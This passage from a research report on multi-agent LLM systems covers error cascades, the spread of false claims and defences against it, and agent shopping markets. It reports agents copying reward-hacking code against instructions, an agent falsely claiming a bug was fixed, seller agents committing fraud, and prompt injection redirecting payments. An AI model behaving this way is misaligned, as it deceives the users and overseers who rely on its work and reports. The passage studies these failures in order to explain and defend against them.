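Cascades are also easy to break, because they depend on the evidence of only the first few people. In the same example, Bikhchandani and colleagues added occasional public signals, each as reliable as a private one. With an average of ten such signals per 1,000 people, the chance that the thousandth person was in the correct cascade rose from 81% to 98%. Similarly, checking the plane ticket once could correct a date that five agents have repeated.

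The model also suggests that agents should relay their evidence along with their conclusions. If people could see earlier signals as well as choices, evidence would keep accumulating and a wrong trend would eventually reverse. An agent that relays only "check-in Wednesday" is passing on something like a choice. If it adds the signal, "the flight leaves on Wednesday at 9 p.m. and lands on Thursday at 8 a.m.", the next agent can judge the date for itself. Banerjee also showed that a group may be better off if the first few people can't see each other's choices, so another remedy is for a developer to have agents answer separately before they read each other's answers.

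Letting the best-informed agent go first can even be harmful. In the basic model, if the first person's signal is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, all the others follow her and the group loses their evidence. A team whose strongest model always answers first could have the same problem.

Language models may not weigh evidence as the people in these theoretical models do, and may copy others too readily or not enough. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) applies the theory to agents and adds that social influence causes a cascade only if there is also a feedback loop, in which the agents' choices strengthen the signal that later agents see.

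A test of one agent can predict a cascade, but only if it includes what the agent sees other agents do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers could predict how far posts would spread once they had measured how an agent responded to that number, but predictions that ignored the number failed. A developer who tests the transfer agent with a date relayed by one agent therefore won't learn what it does when three agents repeat that date.

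### A model of how false claims spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much as an epidemiologist models an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. The model has two main parameters. β is the probability that an agent relying on the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the probability that an agent relying on the claim drops it. The probability in the next round is

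*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product ∏ runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim and still does. The second covers an agent that newly adopts it, and the square brackets give the chance that at least one message persuades it. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one message with the wrong date adopts the date 37% of the time. If it reads two such messages, the chance is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. The model gives the second message full weight even if its sender copied the first, so a repeated claim has the same effect as an independently confirmed one.

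Xie and colleagues derive from this equation that a small mistake grows only if β × ρ is greater than δ. ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its links feed back into one another. For five peers that all read each other, ρ is 4. It is 2 for a central agent with four workers and 0 for a one-way chain.

The researchers estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and tracking the codeword for five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each structure.

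| Structure | β | δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Peers who all read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The recovery rate δ was close to zero throughout. This is weak evidence of how often agents would correct a wrong date, because a codeword is neither true nor false, so agents have no reason to reject it. The model fitted the results closely, but that is a weak test because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match four data points per structure.

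The growth condition also fails to predict the spread in the one-way chain. Because ρ is 0 there, a mistake shouldn't grow, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition describes mistakes that multiply through feedback, but a mistake can spread through a chain if each agent passes it to the next.

### What happened in six real frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a meaningful false claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tested teams of three or four agents in six common frameworks. In five of these, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The notice spread even in teams with a reviewer. The figures may be high partly because the researchers put the notice in the agent's own instructions, which it has good reason to trust.

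In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a central agent, the false notice reached 100% of the team when it started with that agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If these rates are shares of the team, even the worker that received the notice often didn't act on it, because one agent in a team of four is 25%. Part of the gap may therefore come from how often the central agent called on that worker, not only from how far the worker's mistake could spread.

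The researchers also measured the effect of correcting the error at different times. When someone intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds of work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. The researchers take this as evidence that errors become harder to reverse, but the measure only counts the bad material produced before the correction. That count would rise with time in almost any system, and it doesn't show whether the agents accepted the correction. The result is still relevant to travel, because a wrong date is usually cheaper to fix before the agents have paid for a hotel and a car.

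The wording of a false claim also had a large effect. In another test, the researchers inserted one false message into teams working on data analysis, mathematics or science questions. When stated plainly, the claim seldom reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, where it did in 46.7% of runs. When presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

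An honest hotel agent wouldn't make deliberate attacks like these. But a wrong check-in date may be as believable as a disguised attack, because it arrives in the usual format from the agent responsible for dates.

### Checking each claim before it is passed on

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that leaves the team's structure unchanged. Software intercepts each message and splits it into single claims, such as "check-in is on Wednesday". It compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims and where they came from, and then sorts it into one of three groups:

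- A claim that follows from the record goes through.
- A claim that contradicts the record goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- A claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts counts as uncertain.

The defence has three settings for uncertain claims. On "Speed", it passes them on with a warning label. On "Balanced", it looks for outside evidence only when the claim comes from an influential agent, such as one that summarises or makes decisions. On "Strict", it looks for outside evidence on every uncertain claim.

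The table shows averages across three frameworks and three kinds of false message. For comparison, the researchers tested agents that reviewed their own messages, a monitor called AGrail that replaces unsafe messages, and a restriction on which agents each agent can hand over to.

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Results both usable and free of it | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
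| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Handover control | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

AGrail and the handover control mostly kept the false claim out by preventing teams from finishing. The new defence let teams finish, but its strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens as its fastest setting and improved the share of usable results by only five percentage points.

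The defence needed the step that holds back or returns false claims. When the researchers removed it, only 3.1% of the results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. That version also used 34,991 tokens per run, some of them to detect a mistake it then let through.

The abstract reports that the defence prevented infection in at least 89% of runs "across operating modes", but that figure is the average for the weakest setting. In LangGraph, the speed setting kept out only 58.3% of the claims presented as company policy. Based on the fitted model, the defence also seems to slow the spread without stopping it. In the AutoGen framework, β fell from 0.26 to 0.05, which is still above the growth threshold, although only 17% of the agents relied on the claim when the run ended.

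On the Lisbon trip, the defence would need access to the ticket or the airline's page. The researchers checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base they had built for their tasks, and a knowledge base like that wouldn't contain one traveller's arrival date. Also, if the software wrongly recorded Wednesday as confirmed, it would then treat the correct date as a contradiction and send it back.

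### Which communication patterns resist a mistake

Studies of faulty agents seem to disagree about which structure is safest. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent produce errors in each of six systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and did programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation tasks. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in systems of equals and 23.7% in chains. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because the systems also had different roles, prompts and numbers of agents.

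In a three-agent programming chain, a faulty coding agent cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent in the same chain to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector to review and correct messages, raised the rate to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. But agents could also be persuaded to drop a valid objection. In one case, an agent pointed out a bug, the faulty coding agent sent back the same bug with a comment saying it had been corrected, and the first agent approved the code.

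Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran a cleaner test of how the way agents are connected matters. They dropped, delayed or altered messages in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, some on shopping websites. In a plain chain, a worker gathered evidence, a verifier checked it, and a final agent decided. A second structure also sent the worker's evidence directly to the final agent. In a third, a supervisor received the worker's evidence and decided alone.

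When messages were faulty, the team with the extra link succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor. Switching to the structure with the extra link while keeping the same models and tasks fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, whereas switching to a different model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5%. According to this controlled test, many of the failures were caused by the team's structure.

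The size of the gap depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues counted success. On some tasks, the final agent had to receive the expected evidence as well as give the right answer, so a run could count as a failure even if its answer was correct. Most of the faults in the main experiment also disrupted the worker's handover of evidence, which is where the extra link helps. When the researchers dropped or altered a message before the worker had its evidence, the extra link made a difference of less than one percentage point.

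The supervisor in this experiment did as badly as the chain, while hierarchies did best in Huang and colleagues' study. This is probably because the leading agent in that study usually saw several agents' answers to the same question, while this supervisor had only one source. Having more than one source seems to matter more than having a leader.

A second route helps only if it provides different information. Sending another copy of a corrupted message didn't help, but having an agent return to the original page did. In one set of 18 runs, the chain failed every time when the first handover was corrupted, but succeeded every time once the team checked the evidence and read the page again. When the same fault also affected the second reading, the chain failed every time.

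The most dangerous messages were those that still looked normal. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. For example, if a relayed message leaves out the arrival time, the transfer agent can still read it and order a car for the wrong hour.

Shopping tasks benefited less from the extra link than most other tasks. When the handover of evidence was lost, the team with the link succeeded between 0% and 53.3% of the time, depending on the model. When the handover was altered, 99.6% of its runs failed. In these tasks, the agent could complete its action on the website before the fault occurred, and the team could then reject the result based on altered evidence. If the purchase were real, trying again might create a duplicate order.

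Links between agents transmit mistakes as well as corrections, so adding more does not always help. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while reading each other's answers. The paper uses a reproduction number, borrowed from epidemiology, to measure roughly how many further adoptions each false claim causes. Below 1, a false claim tends to die out. The number averaged 1.08 overall and was highest, at 1.21, in networks where a few agents had most of the links. A defence that checked claims externally, adjusted how much agents trusted each other and isolated unreliable ones lowered the overall average to 0.81 and the figure for those networks to 0.92.

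*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines whether one network can both answer reliably and keep errors from spreading. According to the paper, changing the links between agents usually also changes how much they communicate. A sparse team may therefore spread fewer mistakes simply because its agents exchange fewer messages, and it may correct fewer for the same reason.

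### When agents copy a forbidden shortcut

Agents can spread bad methods as well as false facts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. He told the agents not to write code aimed at the test and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

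Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and the software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty, so teammates were not the only cause. Vaid traced this cheating to a sentence in the team's instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

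Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped agents from copying it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. The record marked the cheat as rejected but still showed them a method that passed the test.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in the record and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced the number of cheaters to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

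To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the software did not accept or reject any submissions. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055 submissions, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks comes from a single programming problem.

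The choice of model mattered as much as the structure. All the OpenAI models cheated more after seeing a cheat accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A developer could have prevented this failure by changing what the agents saw or by using a different model.

### Would this happen in shopping or travel?

Vaid tested only programming, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Something similar might happen in trip planning if a budget check added up room rates but ignored city tax. One agent could pass the check by leaving out the tax. If a shared record marked its plan as accepted, agents planning other trips might leave out the tax too.

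A mistake would spread this way only among agents that do similar work, can read each other's accepted results and face a flawed check. The Lisbon team mostly doesn't fit, because its flight agent and hotel agent have different jobs and little reason to copy each other's methods. A shopping service that saved successful purchases in a memory shared by all its agents would fit better. Meta's Muse doesn't let different users' agents reach each other, so those agents can't copy each other directly.

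The temptation would often be weaker too, because an honest travel agent can usually find some trip within the budget, whereas an honest agent could never pass the test in Vaid's problems. An impossible request, such as a week in Lisbon for $300, would be more comparable. Marking bad work as accepted could plausibly encourage copying in travel planning as well, but the 94% and 44% figures shouldn't be used as estimates for it.

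They are even less relevant to the wrong hotel date, which the transfer agent copies because it believes the date is correct, not because copying it helps pass a check. The experiments on shopping websites by Zhou and colleagues are more relevant, but they inserted the faults on purpose. Their results show how much damage a bad message can do, but not how often a shopping or travel team would produce one.

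## What goes wrong when a shopper's agent deals with sellers' agents?

The hotel agent on the Lisbon team passed on a wrong date by accident. If the message had come from an agent working for the hotel, a missing or misleading detail might have been deliberate, because the hotel and the traveller want different things.

Suppose the traveller will pay up to $200 a night and the hotel will accept $140 or more. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so the two agents are bargaining over how to divide $60. Each agent knows only its own side's limit. On a team, an agent should pass on whatever the next one needs, but a buyer's agent that reveals the $200 limit will probably get an offer of $199. It still has to share some information. If it doesn't mention that the traveller lands at 11 p.m., the hotel's agent has no reason to mention that the front desk closes at 10 p.m.

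The hotel's messages are also partly sales talk, which the buyer's agent has to read but can't take at face value. Offers arrive at different times, so a buyer's agent with one acceptable offer doesn't know whether a better one is coming, or whether the first will still be open by then. An orchestrator, by contrast, can wait for all its specialists to report because it knows how many it has.

### A simulated market with 300 sellers

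*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the Microsoft simulation mentioned earlier, which tests all of this at once with 100 virtual customers and 300 virtual businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses and send them text messages. A business's agent cannot contact customers first, but it can reply with text or with an order proposal, a structured offer that lists items, quantities and prices. To buy something, the customer's agent sends a payment that names the proposal it accepts.

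The researchers invented all the data for two markets, one in Mexican food and one in home contractors. In one sample request, a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent doesn't know at first which restaurants have live music or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know her budget.

The researchers score each purchase by its utility to the customer:

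utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

*P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a complete purchase is worth to her, set at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. Buying them for $10 gives a utility of $12 at a restaurant with the live music she wants, and −$10 at one without it. The missing music lowers her utility by $22, while overpaying by a dollar lowers it by only $1. An agent's score therefore depends more on checking that a business fits the request than on finding a low price.

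Adding up the utilities of all customers gives consumer welfare. For comparison, the researchers calculated the welfare from four simple rules for choosing among all the businesses that sell the right items:

- Pick one at random.
- Pick the cheapest, without knowing the amenities.
- Pick at random among those with the right amenities, without knowing the prices.
- Pick the cheapest of those with the right amenities, which is the best possible result.

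### What agents achieved with a good shortlist

When the market gave each customer's agent the three best matches for the request, several models came close to the best possible welfare. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, by Bansal and colleagues, reports this for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the accompanying blog post adds GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini also beat the third rule, a random pick among businesses with the right amenities. Unless the shortlist itself favoured cheap businesses, these agents must have asked about amenities and considered price.

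In a more realistic version, the agents wrote their own search queries and received ten results per page, matched on the items for sale. Welfare was lower, but the commercial models still beat the first two rules. Letting agents talk to each other helped here, because the search results did not list the amenities and the agents had to ask about them.

The smaller open-weight models lost more when they had to search for themselves. One of them, Qwen3-14B, did badly even with the ideal shortlist, so a better market would not have fixed its failures. It sometimes stopped before paying, and at other times bought from one business after another for no apparent reason.

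### Why a longer list led to worse purchases

When Bansal and colleagues raised the limit on search results from three to 100, welfare fell for every model. A longer list ought to help, since an agent could question 100 restaurants, while a person has time to ring only three. The table combines the paper's percentages with the rounded welfare figures in Microsoft's post, where the best possible welfare is about 2,200.

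| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Change | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | −65.4% | 10–15 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | −44% | about 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about −21% | over 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about −8% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | −4.3% | 5–10 |

The text of the post puts GPT-5's lower figure at 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% in the paper.

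A perfect agent could not lose from a longer list, since it could ignore the extra 97 businesses, so the loss must come from how these agents handled the list. Contacting too few businesses doesn't fully explain the loss, because Gemini contacted nearly all of them and still lost about a fifth of its welfare, while GPT-4.1 sent a few messages and lost little. GPT-4.1 seems to have been better at guessing which businesses were worth contacting. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

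Bansal and colleagues suggest that two problems combine when an agent talks to more unsuitable businesses. The extra conversations fill up its context, and early offers are more likely to be poor. An agent that tends to accept early offers will then buy the wrong thing more often. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test the two problems separately.

The loss is a structural failure in this report's sense, because the same agents made better purchases when they could reach three businesses than when they could reach 100. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as the gap between GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 shows. GPT-5's result probably understates its ability, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning.

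### How often the first offer wins

First-proposal bias is the tendency to accept the first offer received without waiting to compare later ones. Bansal and colleagues measured it by recording whether each customer's agent paid for the first, second or third proposal it received. Microsoft's post gives these shares:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
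| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The lowest share the paper mentions is 60%, for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. Qwen3-14B made no purchases in the test the table covers.

The 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first reported in the paper's abstract is quite uncertain, because each model probably made only about 15 purchases. Every share in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth. If so, Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal 14 times and the third once, a ratio of 14 to 1, and a single different choice would have cut the ratio to 6.5 to 1. GPT-4.1's ratio for contractors was 4.5 to 1, which is below the abstract's range. The bias itself is very likely real, because an agent choosing at random among three offers would almost never pick the first one 14 times out of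 15.

It is less clear whether the bias harmed the customers in this test. A companion test, which varied the order of the search results, used three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among the three positions, so they favored the first offer to arrive but not the first business listed. Bansal and colleagues don't state whether the competing proposals were also identical. If they were, an agent that took the first one lost nothing and saved some time, and the habit would do harm only in markets where proposals differ.

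If the offers differ, the cost of accepting the first one depends on how they differ. Suppose three suitable restaurants set their prices independently, following a bell curve with an average of $11 and a standard deviation of $1. The first offer costs $11 on average and the cheapest of the three about $10.15, so an agent that doesn't wait gives up about 85 cents. If the first restaurant to answer has no live music and the agent doesn't check, the customer loses $22. The 85 cents is small by comparison, so an agent that accepts the first *suitable* offer does nearly as well as one that waits for all three. This may explain how models with a strong first-proposal bias could still come close to the best possible welfare when they had a good shortlist.

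In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faced three buyers who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, so their first offers didn't show how much each could afford. An untrained agent bargained with one buyer and settled at $19.00, just $0.25 above its cost. It never learned that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. An agent trained for this kind of bargaining asked all three for $34.99, watched how they responded, and sold for $32.50, a profit of $13.75. This is one pair of transcripts, and the agent was selling rather than buying, but settling early clearly reduced the untrained agent's profit.

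### When speed matters more than the offer

When buyers are impatient, a business gains more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. Gagan Bansal summarized this as "Speed beats quality" in a talk about *Magentic Marketplace*. Suppose a restaurant cuts the price of its flautas from $11 to $9 but answers second. If customers' agents behave like Sonnet 4.5 in the table, almost none of them will choose the cheaper plate, and the restaurant will lose $2 on each plate it would have sold anyway. It would do better to spend that money on answering faster. A restaurant that is reliably first could raise its price, as long as the offer stayed acceptable.

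Businesses in the simulation did not learn from earlier sales, so none cut its quality or raced to answer sooner. A race for speed is a prediction from the buyers' behaviour, and it is reasonable if the bias persists among commercial agents. Speed would bring no advantage, however, if the market's rules delivered every offer to the buyer at the same moment.

Most models can compare offers shown side by side. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, with all the options on one page, and then repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, although some still favoured the top of the list. First-proposal bias therefore seems to come more from failing to wait for other offers than from being unable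 to compare them. To confirm this, a tester would have to give the same models the same offers once together and once in sequence.

Position on the page still matters, however. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of marketing to shopping agents, found a bias towards the first option so strong that any test of what agents choose has to control for it.

### Do newer models bargain better?

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has since tested newer models in a simpler market, with one buyer's agent, one seller's agent and one product. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, as well as the older GPT-4.1. It measures how good a deal the agent gets when it bargains. It doesn't repeat the first-proposal test, because the buyer has no other seller to wait for.

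The score is the share of the available gain that goes to the buyer:

score = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

For the Lisbon room, where the buyer would pay at most $200 and the seller would accept no less than $140, a price of $170 scores 0.5 and a price of $197 scores 0.05. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so the buyer's agent had to negotiate to get any deal worth having. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

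Nearly all the deals closed, but every model scored at or near zero. On a test that only recorded completed purchases, they would have scored almost perfectly. Microsoft also checked whether the agents took sensible steps, such as gathering information and making counteroffers before giving way. GPT-4.1 did neither in 95% of the tasks. The three newer models bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs but still got poor prices. Explicitly telling the models to get the best outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

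Newer models seem to have learned to haggle but not to get good deals. But Gemini 3 Flash also played the seller in every task, with less reasoning effort than it had as a buyer. It captured nearly all the gain as a seller and nearly none as a buyer, even against a copy of itself. A difference in model strength can't explain that, so the cause is probably a difference between the two roles, possibly that the seller always made the first proposal.

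Trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) suggest how opening first could help. Agents on both sides of a market posted prices at which they would buy or sell. The side that moved first tried to secure a profit, and its opening prices varied widely. The other side's opening prices clustered around that first offer, and virtually all were at the agent's own limit, which left it no profit. One model, GPT Small, partly reversed the pattern. Microsoft could check whether the same thing happened in its test by letting the buyer open half the negotiations. If the buyers' scores then rose, the poor deals would be partly a structural failure.

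Agents can also bargain for too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers' and sellers' agents negotiated supply contracts without knowing each other's private information, and a deal lost value with each round of delay. They reached agreement 98% to 99% of the time, after about three rounds. Their deals realised about 95% of the possible joint gain before counting the delay, and about 66% after counting it. Ideally rational agents would have settled in one round if the buyer opened, or an average of one and a half if the seller did, and kept between 93% and 100% of the gain.

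In that benchmark, a rational buyer opens with an offer that the seller has good reason to accept at once. Accepting the first offer is therefore a mistake only when better offers are likely and waiting does little harm. Waiting usually does little harm to someone choosing dinner or headphones, but an agent booking the last hotel room in Lisbon on a holiday weekend could lose the room by holding out for more offers.

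The joint gain in these negotiations was almost the same whichever agent made the first offer. This is consistent with the idea that the first proposal favours its maker, because a deal at $141 and a deal at $199 create the same $60 of joint gain and differ only in how the two sides split it.

### What happens when sellers mislead

Businesses in Microsoft's simulated market wrote their own descriptions, which let them cheat. Bansal and colleagues tried invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two versions of prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the model reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often sent every payment to the dishonest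 business. The smaller models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.

All these models faced the same market and the same tricks, so the large differences between them suggest that the model is the main cause. Claude Haiku often bought fake Christmas bargains and Claude Opus never did, which supports the same conclusion. A market can still limit the damage by checking what sellers write, but shoppers need that protection less if their agent runs on a resistant model.

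Ordinary marketing is harder to classify as manipulation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of a seller's cue as the price increase that would cancel it out. If an agent is as likely to choose an $11 mug with a "bestseller" badge as the same mug without one at $10, the badge is worth $1 to the seller. The agents responded to some cues but not others, and their responses did not simply match those of human shoppers. A cue can have a high dollar value just because a model is not very sensitive to price, so the dollar values can't simply be used to rank models by how easily they are swayed.

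A buyer's agent can, in principle, check whether a restaurant really won an award. Checking is harder when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic does when he recommends a new gearbox. Economists call such services credence goods because the customer has to take the expert's word for it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market of this kind with agents on both sides. In experiments with GPT-5.1 where the agents dealt with each other only once and the sellers had no liability, the sellers' agents regularly made offers on which a customer should expect to lose money, and the market largely broke down.

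Repeated dealings made the market much more efficient because far more customers took part, but sellers' agents still committed widespread fraud. They kept their customers, apparently because the buyers' agents chose mostly on price and gave little weight to how a seller had treated them. Human buyers often punish a dishonest mechanic by going elsewhere, whereas these agents crowded towards single sellers. This herding matters more when many shoppers use the same model.

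The behaviour of the sellers' agents also depended on their goals. They were dishonest by default and when told to maximise their own earnings, but when told to care about fairness or the total gain, they cooperated with customers and brought the market close to full efficiency. A shopper can't control those instructions, and a firm has an obvious reason to prefer the version that earns more.

### A market with real goods

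In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their actual belongings. This comes closer to testing whether people are happy with what their agents buy, which experiments with invented restaurants can't do. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel without human approval.

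Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know what distinguished the runs or which of them was real. The real one was an all-Opus run. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

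The market mostly worked well. The agents found matches among more than 500 items and made counteroffers in plain language, and 46% of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for such a service. But the agents also made some odd choices. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, presumably because it had learned his tastes from a short interview that didn't cover what he owned.

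Several bidders pushed up the price of a lab-grown ruby, so these agents evidently did not just take the first price they saw. Anthropic did not measure first-proposal bias, but its market's design made speed less important than in Microsoft's. The software let agents act one at a time in random order, so a seller could not win by having a faster server.

### Did people with weaker agents get worse deals?

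In the two mixed runs, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku (*p* = 0.001). When the same item sold through Opus in one run and through Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more for it on average. Across all 782 deals from the four runs, after allowing for differences between items, an Opus agent earned an estimated $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those amounts are 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05.

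The most striking examples exaggerate the typical gap. The ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku, and a broken folding bike sold for $65 and $38. Opus sellers also received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. More than half of that $5.55 difference probably reflects the mix of items, because Haiku buyers paid an estimated $2.45 more after adjusting for the item. Even the adjusted figures could be somewhat too high, since Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

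Much of this is a transfer between colleagues, because the seller gains whatever Haiku overpays. The smaller number of deals is a different kind of loss, because a trade that never happens can leave both people worse off.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier simulation of consumer markets, also found that users with less capable agents lost significant amounts of money when dealing with stronger ones. The two studies make it fairly likely that the gap would also appear in commercial markets, where a large retailer could afford a better model than many of its customers use, but neither shows how large it would be. Project Deal's participants were colleagues with little reason to exploit each other, and some had asked their agents to be nice.

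### Did they notice?

Participants mostly did not seem to notice the difference between having Opus and having Haiku as their agent. After the trading, they saw the results of all four runs and ranked them from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other. The average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals.

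This evidence is weaker than that on prices. A 17 to 11 split would be unsurprising if people had no preference (*p* = 0.345), but also if about 60% of people could tell the difference. A sample of 28 is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. The fairness scale has another weakness, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out and leave an average near 4.

Still, most people probably didn't notice. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65 for it. Participants in Project Deal could at least compare four outcomes for the same belongings, but an ordinary shopper sees only one.

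Telling an agent to bargain hard did not reliably help either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews, and their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, which could easily be due to chance. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked. That agent bought the broken bike for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

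## What happens when many shoppers rely on the same few models?

A shopper's agent can bargain well and still get a poor result because thousands of other agents are trying to buy the same thing. The agents affect one another through room availability, stock and prices, even though they never exchange messages.

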